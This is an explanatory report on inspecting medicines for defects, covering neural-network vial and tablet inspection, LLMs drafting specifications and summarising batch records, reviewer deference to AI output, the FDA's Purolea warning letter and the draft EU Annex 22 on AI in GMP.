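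Another approach trains only on good units, which suits factories that have few defective ones. Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line*, trained a network to compress and redraw photographs of plastic vials. Because the network was trained only on good vials, it redraws defects badly. In one example it turned a burn mark into a bubble, and the difference between the photograph and the redrawn version revealed the burn. The system scores this difference as 1 minus the similarity of the two images and rejects the vial if the score is high.

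Each product in that study was a strip of five vials. The software took three photographs of the strip and examined four regions of each vial in each photograph, giving 60 image patches (3 × 5 × 4). It rejected the strip if it classified any patch as defective. This rule protects patients but increases false alarms. If each patch had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, the software would reject 5.8 per cent of good strips (1 − 0.999⁶⁰).

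### One batch of 100,000 vials

Suppose a batch has 100,000 vials, of which 100 are defective, and the classifier makes the wrong decision on 1 per cent of the defective vials and 1 per cent of the good ones. A confusion matrix sets out the results:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Good | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

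Sensitivity (the share of defective vials rejected) and specificity (the share of good vials accepted) are both 99 per cent, but precision (the share of rejected vials that are defective) is only 9 per cent, or 99 out of 1,098.

Precision depends heavily on how common defects are, so a figure from a test set with equal numbers of good and defective units is a poor guide to precision on a production line. The best network in the tablet study had a precision of 88 per cent on such a set. With the same error rates and one defective tablet in a thousand, its precision would be below 1 per cent.

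A manager who opens the reject bin sees 999 good vials going to waste. If each vial costs $20, a looser threshold that cuts false rejects from 1 to 0.2 per cent would save 799 vials, or about $16,000, per batch. If the same change raises false accepts from 1 to 5 per cent, the factory would ship five defective vials instead of one. The extra four would probably go unnoticed, because quality staff check only a sample of the accepted units. A random sample of 800 vials from a batch with five defective ones would have about a 4 per cent chance of including any of them.

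Many factories have people re-inspect the rejected units, which recovers good vials without changing the threshold but can also let defective ones through. If the inspectors recognise 95 per cent of the 99 defective vials in the bin, about five go back into the batch, which is more than the machine missed.

### What the comparisons found

None of the studies in the table below tested people, a rule-based camera and a neural network on the same units. *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy* (Jambon, Forat and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, comparing people with a rule-based camera on 16 vials. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) covers manufactured components in general, but shows how written acceptance rules can reduce a network's false rejects.

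| Study and method | Defective units | False accepts | Good units | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jambon, people | 10 vials, 30 inspections | 0% | 6 vials, 18 inspections | 0% |
| Jambon, rule-based camera, 50 ml vials | 5 vials, 150 inspections | 23% | 3 vials, 90 inspections | 22% |
| Jambon, rule-based camera, 10 ml vials | 5 vials, 150 inspections | 95% | 3 vials, 90 inspections | 42% |
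| Ferrari and Zanarini, network, vial strips | 141 | about 3% | 120 | 4–5% |
| Mahmood, network, tablets like those in training | 100 | 11% | 100 | 12% |
| Mahmood, same network, another tablet dataset | 43 | 37% | 149 | 1% |
| *Region-Aware*, network plus rules, components | 104 | 0% | 276 | 11% |

The perfect human score is less impressive than it looks, because the operators had trained on the collection the test vials came from and the particles were large, with glass fragments of at least 224 micrometres. The camera was a small hospital machine, so its very poor results on 10 ml vials don't represent an industrial line. Jambon and colleagues suspect that the machine failed to stir up the particles properly, and better software would not help if a particle never came into view.

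The vial-strip network did much better on a harder test, a customer's own kit of defective and good products. Its developers had to match human inspectors on the same kit, but they do not report the inspectors' score. They also ran each product through the machine ten times and counted a defective one as correctly classified if the machine rejected it at least seven times, whereas each strip on a production line goes through only once.

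For the components, the network alone would have rejected 576 of every 1,000 good parts. Adding rules based on the manufacturer's acceptance criteria cut this to 109 without causing any misses among the 104 defective parts. Manufacturers can therefore sometimes reduce a high false-reject rate without loosening the threshold.

The second tablet dataset is more concerning. It showed a different product photographed with different equipment, and nobody adjusted the network for it. Misses rose from 11 in 100 to 16 in 43, while false rejects fell from 12 in 100 to 2 in 149. In a factory, this change would look like an improvement because fewer tablets would be rejected. Most of the 12 networks that Mahmood and colleagues tested also missed more defects on the second dataset.

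### Too few defects to test on

A test needs many defective units to show that a classifier rarely misses defects. The formula used for sampling tablets, (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the probability that a classifier with miss rate p catches all n independent defective units in a test. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 per cent therefore requires 299 defective units with no misses, or 473 with one miss. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent requires 2,995 with no misses. The network caught all 104 defective components, which at the same confidence level is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 2.8 per cent.

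If one vial in a thousand is defective, a factory must make about 300,000 vials to collect 299 defective ones, and about 3 million to collect 2,995. That may be feasible when all types of defect are counted together. But a classifier can be excellent at finding fibres and poor at finding cracks, so each serious type of defect needs its own test. If one vial in 100,000 is cracked, the factory would have to make about 30 million vials to collect 299 cracked ones.

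Factories make up for the shortage by creating defects deliberately. For *Development of an Adaptable Qualification Test Set for Personnel* (2025), van den Born-Bondt, Huizinga and colleagues chipped glass from pipettes, cut up rubber stoppers, pulled fibres from paper towels and used clumps of talc as particles. Experienced inspectors helped refine the results until they resembled real defects. Such imitations are a sensible way to test people, who already know what a particle is, but a network may learn features that real defects lack. In the tablet study, pharmacists had made 71 per cent of the defects by hand, and the published results do not separate these from natural ones. The researchers also removed borderline tablets, which are the most likely to be misclassified.

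Software can also generate artificial images, which Delgado recommends for enlarging training sets. However, neither artificial images nor repeated photographs of the same unit add independent defective units to a test. The vial-strip network trained on 2,815,200 image patches from only 782 strips. The hospital camera shows why the number of physical units matters. In 30 inspections of each vial, it always missed the large glass particle in one 10 ml vial and always found the one in a 50 ml vial. The 60 inspections measure the camera's performance on those two vials very well, but provide little information about its performance on others. Developers also have to keep all photographs of a unit in the same data set, or the network may recognise a particular scratch in the test from its training. Mahmood and colleagues checked their photographs for this.

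A network trained on mislabelled images can learn to repeat the mistakes. ISPE's *Vision Inspection Using Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence* describes how an industry team used 2,500 images checked by people and 17,300 labelled by the old inspection machine. The old machine rejected too many good vials, and the network learned to do the same. An early version recognised only eight of 37 falsely rejected units as good. After training on more varied images, it recognised 24. This is encouraging, though a network that accepted everything would have recognised all 37. A crack on the far side of a vial causes a subtler labelling problem. The photograph shows intact glass, so labelling it "cracked" trains the network to treat intact glass as a defect.

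Lighting changes cause errors even if the product stays the same. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tested a detector on a public collection of images of objects, including vials, under several kinds of light. Its average score for separating good from defective images fell by as much as 6.7 points, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Underexposure lowered the score, but overexposure made little difference. In *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026), changing only the background lowered the performance of several detectors by 1.7 to 16 percentage points. An inspection machine has a fixed background and its own lamps, so these changes should be smaller. But lamps age and lenses get dirty, which causes the same kind of drift as in a spectrometer.

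A network trained only on chips and cracks cannot be relied on to recognise other defects, such as a dead insect. Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma (2026), in *Mahalanobis PatchCore*, note that defective samples are sometimes unavailable when engineers design a system. Their detector, tested on ampoules and freeze-dried vials, compares each part of an image with stored examples from good products. Methods like this can flag an unknown type of defect if it looks sufficiently unlike normal variation, but they may miss a particle that resembles a bubble. Networks trained on plenty of data can also perform poorly on unusual cases. A related system at the drug company GSK, which counts microbial colonies on laboratory plates, was trained on more than 50,000 images. *Beyond Human Performance* (Mandal, Rachidi and colleagues, 2026) reports only 0.6 per cent false negatives for this system, but worse performance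 on heavily contaminated or unclear plates.

### Where the network has the advantage

Inspectors spend hours looking for defects that are almost never there. They get tired and distracted, and they differ in what they consider acceptable. A network applies the same threshold throughout a shift. Suppose a rested inspector missed 5 per cent of visible defects, a tired one missed 20 per cent, and a network always missed 3 per cent. Of the 100 defective vials in the example batch, the network would let through three and the tired inspector 20. The human figures are invented, and a factory would need to measure its own inspectors under working conditions. Annual qualification tests may overstate their performance, because 10 to 20 per cent of the units in a typical test set are defective, and people find it easier to stay alert when defects are common.

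There is less published evidence that networks outperform people than that they outperform older software. *Applying Machine Learning to the Visual Inspection of Filled Injectable Drug Products* (2023), an industry review, found that networks detected defects better than conventional tools and made fewer false rejects. Delgado describes the same result at Amgen, without giving figures. An earlier study of cloudy vaccines, *The Automated Inspection of Opaque Liquid Vaccines* (2020), concluded that networks almost match people. But it treated the human labels as 100 per cent correct, so no network could have scored higher than the people who supplied them.

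It is probably best for the network to inspect every unit and for people to examine the uncertain cases and a sample of the units it accepted. Most companies still check the sample by hand because people are better at noticing new or unexpected defects. Delgado says that training and maintaining a network may not be worth the cost for small batches.

### What a photograph cannot show

A tablet with 92 per cent of its intended dose looks the same as one with the full dose. A tablet that dissolves too slowly because of overmixing, or that contains a few parts per million of a nitrosamine, also looks normal. In Mahmood and colleagues' dataset, "normal" means only that pharmacists saw nothing wrong with the tablet. Appearance occasionally gives a clue to the contents, as when a solution turns yellow or a drug forms crystals, and a camera can check the fill level of a vial. Diethylene glycol (DEG)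 gives no such clue, because it is as clear and colourless as the solvents it replaces. Even a classifier that caught every loose cap and visible particle could therefore have accepted the whole batch of Coldrif.

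## Language models in specifications, batch records and release decisions

A medicine's specification lists the tests each batch must pass, such as a test for diethylene glycol (DEG) in a syrup, and the batch record lets reviewers see whether a test was skipped. Drug makers have begun to use large language models (LLMs) to draft specifications and help review batch records. If an LLM leaves a necessary test out of the specification, a bad batch can pass all the listed tests.

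### From blank form to released batch

A batch record begins as a master copy that sets out each step of production, and staff fill in a fresh copy for every batch. *From Paper to Structured JSON* (Agarwal, Bendre and Rojkova, 2026) includes part of a sample record for paracetamol tablets. The excerpt lists the blender, tablet press and metal detector, and the date each is due for recalibration. The operator must weigh out 50.0 ± 0.5 kg of paracetamol, record the actual weight, and sign and date the entry. The blender then runs for 15 minutes at 12 revolutions per minute, and a formula gives the expected yield. Complete records also contain laboratory results and deviation reports, and many exceed 100 pages.

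In another example, the yield of capsules must be between 95.0 and 103.0 per cent of the theoretical amount. A yield of 92 per cent may mean only that powder stuck to the equipment, or it may mean that somebody left out part of an ingredient. A reviewer would therefore want an explanation before approving the batch.

A reviewer has to check the whole batch record before release. In the European Union, the Qualified Person then takes responsibility for the batch complying with the law, the medicine's authorisation and GMP (*Handling of unexpected deviations*, a 2016 post by the British medicines regulator, MHRA). Agarwal and colleagues, who work for the software vendor MasterControl, put the review at about three hours per record. At that rate, a factory that makes 100 batches a month would need about 300 hours of reviewing a month, or roughly two full-time staff.

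Review by exception reduces this work. An electronic system collects readings from the equipment and compares them with preset limits. Bosshard, Schneider and Fretz explain that it reports only exceptions and deviations, and that people normally do not review the rest. PharmTech's *Review by Exception* describes a version in which staff also resolve exceptions during production, so almost none remain open when the batch is complete.

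The method helps because someone who reads a hundred pages of normal values may well overlook the abnormal one, while software compares every value with its limit. But people then see only what the rules select. A rule for blending time will flag a run of 11 minutes. If nobody wrote a rule for how long damp granules may wait before drying, the software will not flag a batch that stands over a weekend.

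Ordinary rules are also bad at catching problems described in free text. An operator's comment such as "powder looked damp, carried on" contains no number outside a limit. An LLM could read every comment and flag that one, which would make review by exception safer. But if the LLM classed the comment as unimportant, the reviewer would never see it, whereas a reviewer doing a full review could have noticed it.

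### Drafts, summaries and suggested causes

Drug factories probably use LLMs mainly to write deviation reports. In PharmTech's *Manufacturing Intelligence Episode 1* (2026), Rick Jaenisch of Open Biopharma calls this the industry's most significant use of generative AI and estimates that it saves the writer one to four hours per report. He also warns of "work slop", careless AI text that takes up more of reviewers' time than it saved the writer. Outsourced Pharma (2026) lists other places where companies may use AI, including specifications, operating procedures, batch records and investigations of failed laboratory tests.

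Some companies also want help finding root causes. Salami, Smith-Goettler and Yadav (2024), of Merck & Co., proposed using LLMs to draw on a company's records of past incidents, and Fujifilm's tool now does roughly that. But old records can be a poor guide. *It's Not the AI,... It's the Way You Use It* (2025), an article based on expert interviews, describes people closing investigations in a hurry and blaming "human error". Suppose a worn feeder has made several batches of tablets underweight, and investigators blamed the operator each time. An LLM that searches their reports will find the same explanation in each one and may suggest the operator again. If the factory then retrains the operator and closes the case, the worn feeder will continue to produce underweight tablets.

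Bechmann and Albrechtsen (2026) argue in *Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making* that LLMs can move from supporting decisions to making some of them, including in the review of batch records and suppliers' certificates of analysis. Their proposal requires several layers of control, such as checks on the model's inputs and outputs. There seems to be no public case of an LLM recommending the release of a real batch. The draft EU annex would exclude LLMs from critical uses.

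Few published tests use real factory documents. Agarwal and colleagues tested a system that splits a scanned batch record into pieces, has an LLM convert each piece into structured data, and joins the results. On three real records of 15, 44 and 66 pages, it captured all the formulas, units and conditional instructions correctly. But it was only 75 to 83 per cent accurate on the details of individual steps, and it read about 85 per cent of handwritten entries correctly. At 80 per cent accuracy, about 40 steps in a 200-step record would need correcting.

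Some of the errors came from handwriting over printed text, or from abbreviations that only one factory used. Others came from tables that ran over several pages, where the system sometimes put values in the wrong column. If it put one dryer's temperature in another's column, a later check would compare the wrong number with the limit and might miss a problem. Long accounts of a deviation could also become separated from the corrective action. A small open model read the scans, so a current system would probably do better. The larger gap is that nobody seems to have published a test of how often an LLM recognises a bad batch. Agarwal and colleagues tested how faithfully the system copied a record.

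### A wrong line and a missing line

An LLM drafting a specification for a children's syrup might give the limit for diethylene glycol (DEG) as 1.0 per cent instead of 0.10 per cent. A reviewer who looks up the limit will see that this fabricated figure is wrong. If the LLM leaves out the DEG test altogether, the specification still looks finished. The laboratory carries out every test listed, the syrup passes, and the batch record is complete. A reviewer can find the omission only by knowing that the test belongs there or by comparing the draft with a separate list of tests.

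The best measurements of both errors come from hospitals, where LLMs write clinical notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences. They found fabricated content at a rate of 1.47 per cent and omissions at 3.45 per cent. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that omissions made up 54 to 86 per cent of all errors in three other audits.

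Many omissions are harmless, though. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions and one fabrication in 50 LLM drafts. Six physicians had also written notes on the same patients by hand, and 21 of the 36 relevant notes left out the same item as the LLM, which suggests that most of the missing items were unimportant. The fabrication was a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. All but the least experienced of the six physicians deleted it from the draft.

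Human editing does not reliably remove fabrications. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, medical residents edited summaries written by LLMs and by physicians. Senior physicians judged the edited LLM summaries more complete than the edited physician summaries, but also found slightly more fabricated content in the LLM summaries, most of it minor.

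A factory might use a second LLM to check the first. Fox and colleagues tested this idea on 500 pairs of clinical notes, each a sound note and a copy with one error. They measured how often an LLM gave the flawed copy the lower score, counting ties as half, so that guessing would produce a rate of 0.50. Across eight versions of the checker, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

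Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model no text to examine. To address this, they had the model first list the facts from the doctor's conversation with the patient, then look for each one in the note. The better of two versions still flagged only 37 per cent of the notes with omissions, along with 6 per cent of the sound ones. The original eight checkers answered without reasoning first, and current models that reason at length may do better.

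A specification is a list of tests, and LLMs are better at judging whether an item belongs on a list than at writing a complete list. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) closed this gap for one older model, GPT-5.1, by letting it reason first, but only when the prompt contained a simple rule for what belonged. Reasoning did not help when the model had to work out tests for computer code from a written description. Writing a specification is probably closer to the code task, because the requirements are spread over pharmacopoeias, regulations and knowledge of the particular process.

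People do not seem to share the models' particular difficulty in noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. They presumably noticed some omissions because they knew what such a message should contain.

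Batch records are easier to check for omissions than specifications are, because the master copy lists the required entries and ordinary software can find any that were left blank. The software cannot detect a missing step if an LLM left it out when writing the master copy.

### Purolea

The clearest documented case of AI-written factory documents comes from Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The FDA inspected the factory from 28 to 30 October 2025 and sent a warning letter on 2 April 2026 (FDA, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). The owner told inspectors that she had used AI agents to create specifications, procedures and master production records to comply with FDA rules. The inspectors found that Purolea had distributed its drugs without process validation. The owner replied that she had not known validation was legally required because the AI agent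 had never told her.

Purolea had released finished products without testing them for microbes. It had not adequately tested its ingredients for identity, purity or strength, and it accepted suppliers' certificates of analysis without checking that they were reliable. Some of the ingredients were at high risk of contamination with a substance whose name the FDA redacted. The agency linked that substance to lethal poisonings around the world and said the identity test includes a safety limit for it. The description fits DEG, though this is an inference. The quality unit had also failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release.

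Inspectors also saw faults unrelated to documents: insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that exposed the manufacturing area to the outdoors when it was open.

Purolea told the FDA that it would stop making and distributing drugs, but unexpired products were still on the US market. The FDA asked how the company would verify that these products met their specifications. It also asked Purolea to confirm that it would respond quickly to any complaints or tests that revealed poor quality, with recalls if necessary. In its letter, the FDA did not report any injured patients or failed product tests. It called the drugs "adulterated", a legal term that can apply because of how a drug is made, even if no test has shown a defect. It also classed two of them, for shingles and genital herpes, as unapproved new drugs, which puts those two outside WHO's definition of a substandard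 medicine.

Commentators disagree about how much the AI mattered. Hubmayr's *What You're Not Told by AI*, a post on the engineering society ISPE's blog, treats the case as automation bias, in which people scrutinise a document less because it is polished. Quality Digest argues that Purolea had no functioning quality unit and that all the AI problems in the letter resulted from that. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), takes a similar view. In her reading, the FDA does not object to AI drafts, but nobody at the company knew enough to recognise a bad one.

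The second explanation fits the evidence better. Automation bias requires a reviewer who defers to the machine over their own judgement, and Purolea seems to have had no such reviewer. Companies also fail to test ingredients for other reasons. The first violation in FDA's *Happy Farm Botanicals, Inc* (2026), a September letter, is also a failure to test the identity of ingredients. No one has published what Purolea's owner asked the agent to do. An agent asked for a specification could have written an adequate one without mentioning process validation, which is a separate duty. Still, the AI probably made things worse by producing documents that looked like those of a competent factory. Without them, the owner might have hired a consultant or realised how much was missing.

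Purolea's warning letter was the fourth from the FDA to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). Hubmayr describes it as the first to cite inappropriate use of AI under the GMP rules. An earlier letter, from February 2025, concerned AI-based medical devices marketed without the proper clearance. There appears to be no other public case linking AI-written documents to a GMP failure. But companies rarely publish their deviations, and an inspector who finds a poor specification may have no reason to ask whether AI wrote it.

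### When the reviewer follows the machine

In a factory with a competent quality unit, the main question is whether reviewers still use their own judgement after seeing the model's. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when other evidence contradicts it, can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Review by exception mainly risks the second error.

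*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The AI was simulated, and its suggestions were wrong far more often than a useful product's would be.

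*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) directly measured how often medical experts changed their minds after seeing an AI's estimate. The experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue image was above 25 per cent, then saw the AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, or about 7 per cent of all assessments. The rate must have been higher when the AI was wrong, because the 560 assessments include cases where it was right. Time pressure did not make the experts abandon correct answers more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

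The evidence for automation bias is weaker among experts doing their usual work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on realistic tasks, and the three studies that also used experts on realistic tasks but did find bias reported much weaker effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and people's accountability.

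Batch reviewers are experts who sign for the result, which should make them less likely to defer to a model. But people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, and verifying a summary of a 100-page record can mean reading all 100 pages. Reviewers also rarely see the model fail. If one batch in a hundred is bad and the model misses 5 per cent of the bad ones, it wrongly approves one batch in 2,000. A reviewer handling 100 batches a month would meet such a case about once every 20 months, whereas the radiologists learned to trust their system after ten correct suggestions.

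### Why two checks may count as one

Suppose a model misses 5 per cent of bad batches and a reviewer working alone misses 10 per cent. Of 1,000 bad batches, the model passes 50. If the reviewer judges those 50 independently and misses 10 per cent, five are sold, or 0.5 per cent of the bad batches. A company might well put this figure in its risk assessment.

Now suppose the reviewer simply accepts the model's verdict in 80 per cent of cases. Forty of the 50 go through without a second judgement. The reviewer examines the other ten properly and misses one, so 41 bad batches are sold, or 4.1 per cent. With m for the model's miss rate, r for the reviewer's and d for the share of cases in which the reviewer defers, the general formula is

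share of bad batches passed = m × [d + (1 − d) × r].

The result is about eight times as high as the company assumed, but less than half the 10 per cent that the reviewer would miss alone. The next table shows the results for other values.

| Model misses | Reviewer alone misses | Reviewer defers in | Bad batches passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0% of cases | 0.5% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% | 2.75% |
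| 5% | 10% | 80% | 4.1% |
| 5% | 70% | 0% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 70% | 80% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 10% | 80% | 16.4% |

The 70 per cent is roughly what the physicians missed when they checked messages for planted errors. With a reviewer that weak, deference hardly matters, because the model catches nearly all the bad batches that get caught either way. In the last row, the factory misses more bad batches with the model than it would without it. If a reviewer misses 10 per cent of bad batches when working alone and defers to the model in 80 per cent of cases, this happens once the model misses more than about 12 per cent (0.10 ÷ 0.82). A company therefore needs to know the model's miss rate before it lets reviewers see the output.

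The formula also assumes that the factory stops every bad batch the model flags. If the model raises many false alarms, reviewers may start to dismiss its warnings. If they dismissed 5 per cent of the 950 correct warnings in the example, the factory would release about 48 more bad batches, which is more than it releases because of deference.

### Which reviews restore independence

The most direct remedy is for reviewers to record a verdict before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research, lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. But the tumour experts made their own estimates first and still gave up 38 correct answers. The first verdict should therefore stand, and a third person should settle any disagreement. In the example, if the factory investigates every batch that either the reviewer or the model flags, the share of bad batches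 passed returns to 0.5 per cent.

This takes the full three hours per record, so it cancels most of the time the model was supposed to save. Bechmann and Albrechtsen suggest a quicker version in which a person and the system assess the same records separately, but only for a sample. Sampling one batch in five reduces the share passed only from 4.1 to about 3.4 per cent. The sample is more useful for measuring how often the two disagree when neither has seen the other's answer.

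A factory could also measure how much reviewers defer to the AI by adding copies of old records with known defects to their queue. It would give some of the copies a reassuring AI summary and count how many of each kind the reviewers approve. This would resemble the test sets used to qualify visual inspectors, but with far fewer faults, so that reviewers are no more alert than usual. The factory would need to keep the copies out of the real release system.

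Asking the model to explain itself is less dependable. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Explanations can even increase reliance on the machine, although according to *Trusting the Tool*, they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. A summary that links each statement to the page and line of the batch record makes fabrications easy to check, because the reviewer can look at the original value in seconds. The links don't help reviewers find omissions, because a fact missing from the summary has no link.

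To find omissions, the reviewer needs a checklist that did not come from the model. For a draft specification, the reviewer can build one from the pharmacopoeia, the product's authorisation and the known hazards of its ingredients, then look for each item in the draft. The same method helped the LLM checkers, and people should be able to apply it better than they did, provided the checklist is complete. Such a checklist would have shown Purolea's owner that she needed process validation, even if she had known nothing about it.

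A second LLM is a weak substitute for a separate person. Bechmann and Albrechtsen warn that two models can have overlapping weaknesses and recommend using the second only as a supplement. Two models trained on similar text may well omit the same unusual test. Software with fixed rules complements an LLM better because it fails in different ways.

The article based on expert interviews recommends using LLMs as devil's advocates, to challenge a conclusion that people have already reached. In a root cause investigation, the investigator can identify a cause before consulting the model, which reverses the usual order. A wrong objection from the model then wastes only a little time, whereas an investigator who starts from a wrong cause proposed by the model may never look for another.

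BioPharm International (2026) recommends controlled source documents, qualified reviewers, approval by the quality unit and retained evidence that somebody checked the final version. These controls would have prevented much of what happened at Purolea. However, they establish who approved a document, and a signature doesn't show whether the reviewer studied the full record or briefly read its summary.

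Even when the model and the reviewer work separately, they share one weakness, because they read the same record. Suppose 2 per cent of bad batches leave no trace in their records, because an operator wrote down a false weight or nobody ran the necessary test. The model and the reviewer will both pass those batches. If their other errors are independent and their total miss rates are still 5 and 10 per cent, about 2.2 per cent of bad batches pass, more than four times the 0.5 per cent that would pass if all their errors were independent. Inspectors found falsified data at Sresan, the maker of Coldrif, so a careful reading of its batch record might have revealed nothing. To catch such a batch, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the record, such as weights sent directly from the scales or a laboratory test on a bottle of the finished syrup.

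## What regulators require of AI in medicine factories

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules already apply to factories that use AI, and they make the manufacturer responsible for every batch, regardless of the software its staff used. Regulators are now writing further rules specifically for AI. The most detailed is Annex 22, a July 2025 draft addition to the EU's GMP guide, which would bar large language models (LLMs) from any use that directly affects a medicine's quality. In November 2026 it was still a draft, and the drafters had been reconsidering that exclusion.

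### Duties that apply to any tool

A manufacturer that buys software from a supplier remains responsible for the medicine. According to an ISPE article on the Danish Medicines Agency, whose official Ib Alstrup is rapporteur for Annex 22, a vendor's help does not replace the user's own knowledge. In the United States, the quality unit must approve or reject every specification and procedure that affects a drug's quality. The FDA cited this duty in its warning letter to Purolea, whose owner had used AI agents to write specifications (Drapeau, 2026, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*).

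Rules on validation, change control and data integrity also apply to software. Suppose an engineer raises the rejection threshold on a camera that inspects tablets from 0.40 to 0.60 to reduce waste. The factory validated the camera at 0.40, so it has no evidence of how many defects the camera misses at 0.60. Change control requires staff to assess the new setting, and test it if necessary, before anyone uses it. Data integrity rules require an audit trail, an automatic log of who changed the setting and when.

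In the EU, these duties appear mainly in Chapter 4 (documentation) and Annex 11 (computerised systems) of the GMP guide. Regulators are revising both alongside Annex 22. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* describes the main changes, which include risk management throughout a system's life and closer oversight of suppliers.

Some of the most useful rules have nothing to do with AI. In January 2025, EMA's inspectors revised their advice on sampling glycerol and other excipients at high risk of contamination with diethylene glycol (DEG), according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). Following such advice protects a factory from contaminated ingredients whether or not it uses AI.

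But general duties leave a developer with many questions, such as how many defective tablets a test needs and whether the test may reuse photographs from training. While revising Annex 11 in 2025, the inspectors' group decided to give AI its own annex. IFPMA would have preferred regulators to start from the existing rules and add requirements only for hazards those rules don't cover. It also points out that EU annexes are regulation, not just guidance, so their exact wording matters.

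### Which models the draft covers

The draft's six-page PIC/S text covers models that learned their function from data and that factories use in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The models must be static and deterministic. This wording covers a frozen image classifier and probably a calibration model for a near-infrared sensor, since both learn from examples. The draft applies to factories that make active ingredients or finished medicines.

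The draft doesn't explain what makes an impact direct. Suppose an LLM summarises a batch record for the person who decides whether to release the batch. The summary has little influence if that person also reads the whole record, but if they read only the summary, an omission could put a bad batch on sale. The same software should therefore be classified according to how people use it. Commenting on the draft, ISPE (2025) asked for a definition of "critical" and warned that companies might otherwise interpret the term too cautiously. A company could also interpret it too loosely, by calling an LLM's output "advice" even though nobody checks it.

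### Testing a model before it goes into use

Before testing starts, a process expert must approve a description of the model's task and the data it will receive, including rare variations. The manufacturer then divides the data into subgroups where relevant, for example by site, equipment or defect type, and may set a different pass mark for each.

A case from the consultant Sachin Bhandari, in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, shows why subgroups matter. A European company used an AI tool to propose a risk level for each deviation. The tool was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. It found no words such as "sterile" in the records there, so it rated every deviation low or medium risk, though some should have been high. A separate test on the packaging site's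 records would probably have revealed this. However, a manufacturer can define subgroups only for variations it has thought of, and it may not think of a solvent that contains DEG.

The draft also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. This should stop a factory from replacing its inspectors with a worse system, but the result depends on the measure used, which the draft leaves to the manufacturer. It lists accuracy, sensitivity and specificity among the suitable measures. In a hypothetical batch of a million tablets, 1,000 are defective. Inspectors miss 50 of these and reject 19,980 good tablets, while a model misses 100 and rejects 999 good ones. The model is more accurate, at 99.9 per cent compared with 98.0 for the inspectors, but it lets through twice as many defective tablets.

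The comparison also requires a figure for the old process, and Drapeau says most organisations have never measured their people's error rate. ISPE wanted the rule to apply only where a direct comparison is possible. That would be reasonable for a new process with no predecessor, but it would also give an excuse to a factory that hadn't measured its inspectors' error rate.

The draft's most detailed clauses concern test data. The data must represent the full range of use, their labels must be highly reliable, and each subgroup must be large enough for adequate statistical confidence, though the draft sets no minimum size. A factory that wanted 95 per cent confidence that a classifier misses fewer than 1 per cent of defects would need to test it on 299 defective units with no misses, as calculated earlier. For five types of defect on two production lines, it would need ten such sets, or 2,990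 units. ISPE objected that testing the "full sample space" could be read as testing every possible input, which is often impossible. The draft advises against using data from generative AI to cover a shortage of test data.

Developers may not train a model on its test data, and people who have seen that data should not help train the model. If a company is too small to keep the two groups separate, someone who may have seen the test data can work on training only alongside a colleague who has not. The separation also applies to physical objects, so a factory generally can't train a model on one photograph of a cracked vial and test it on another photograph of the same vial.

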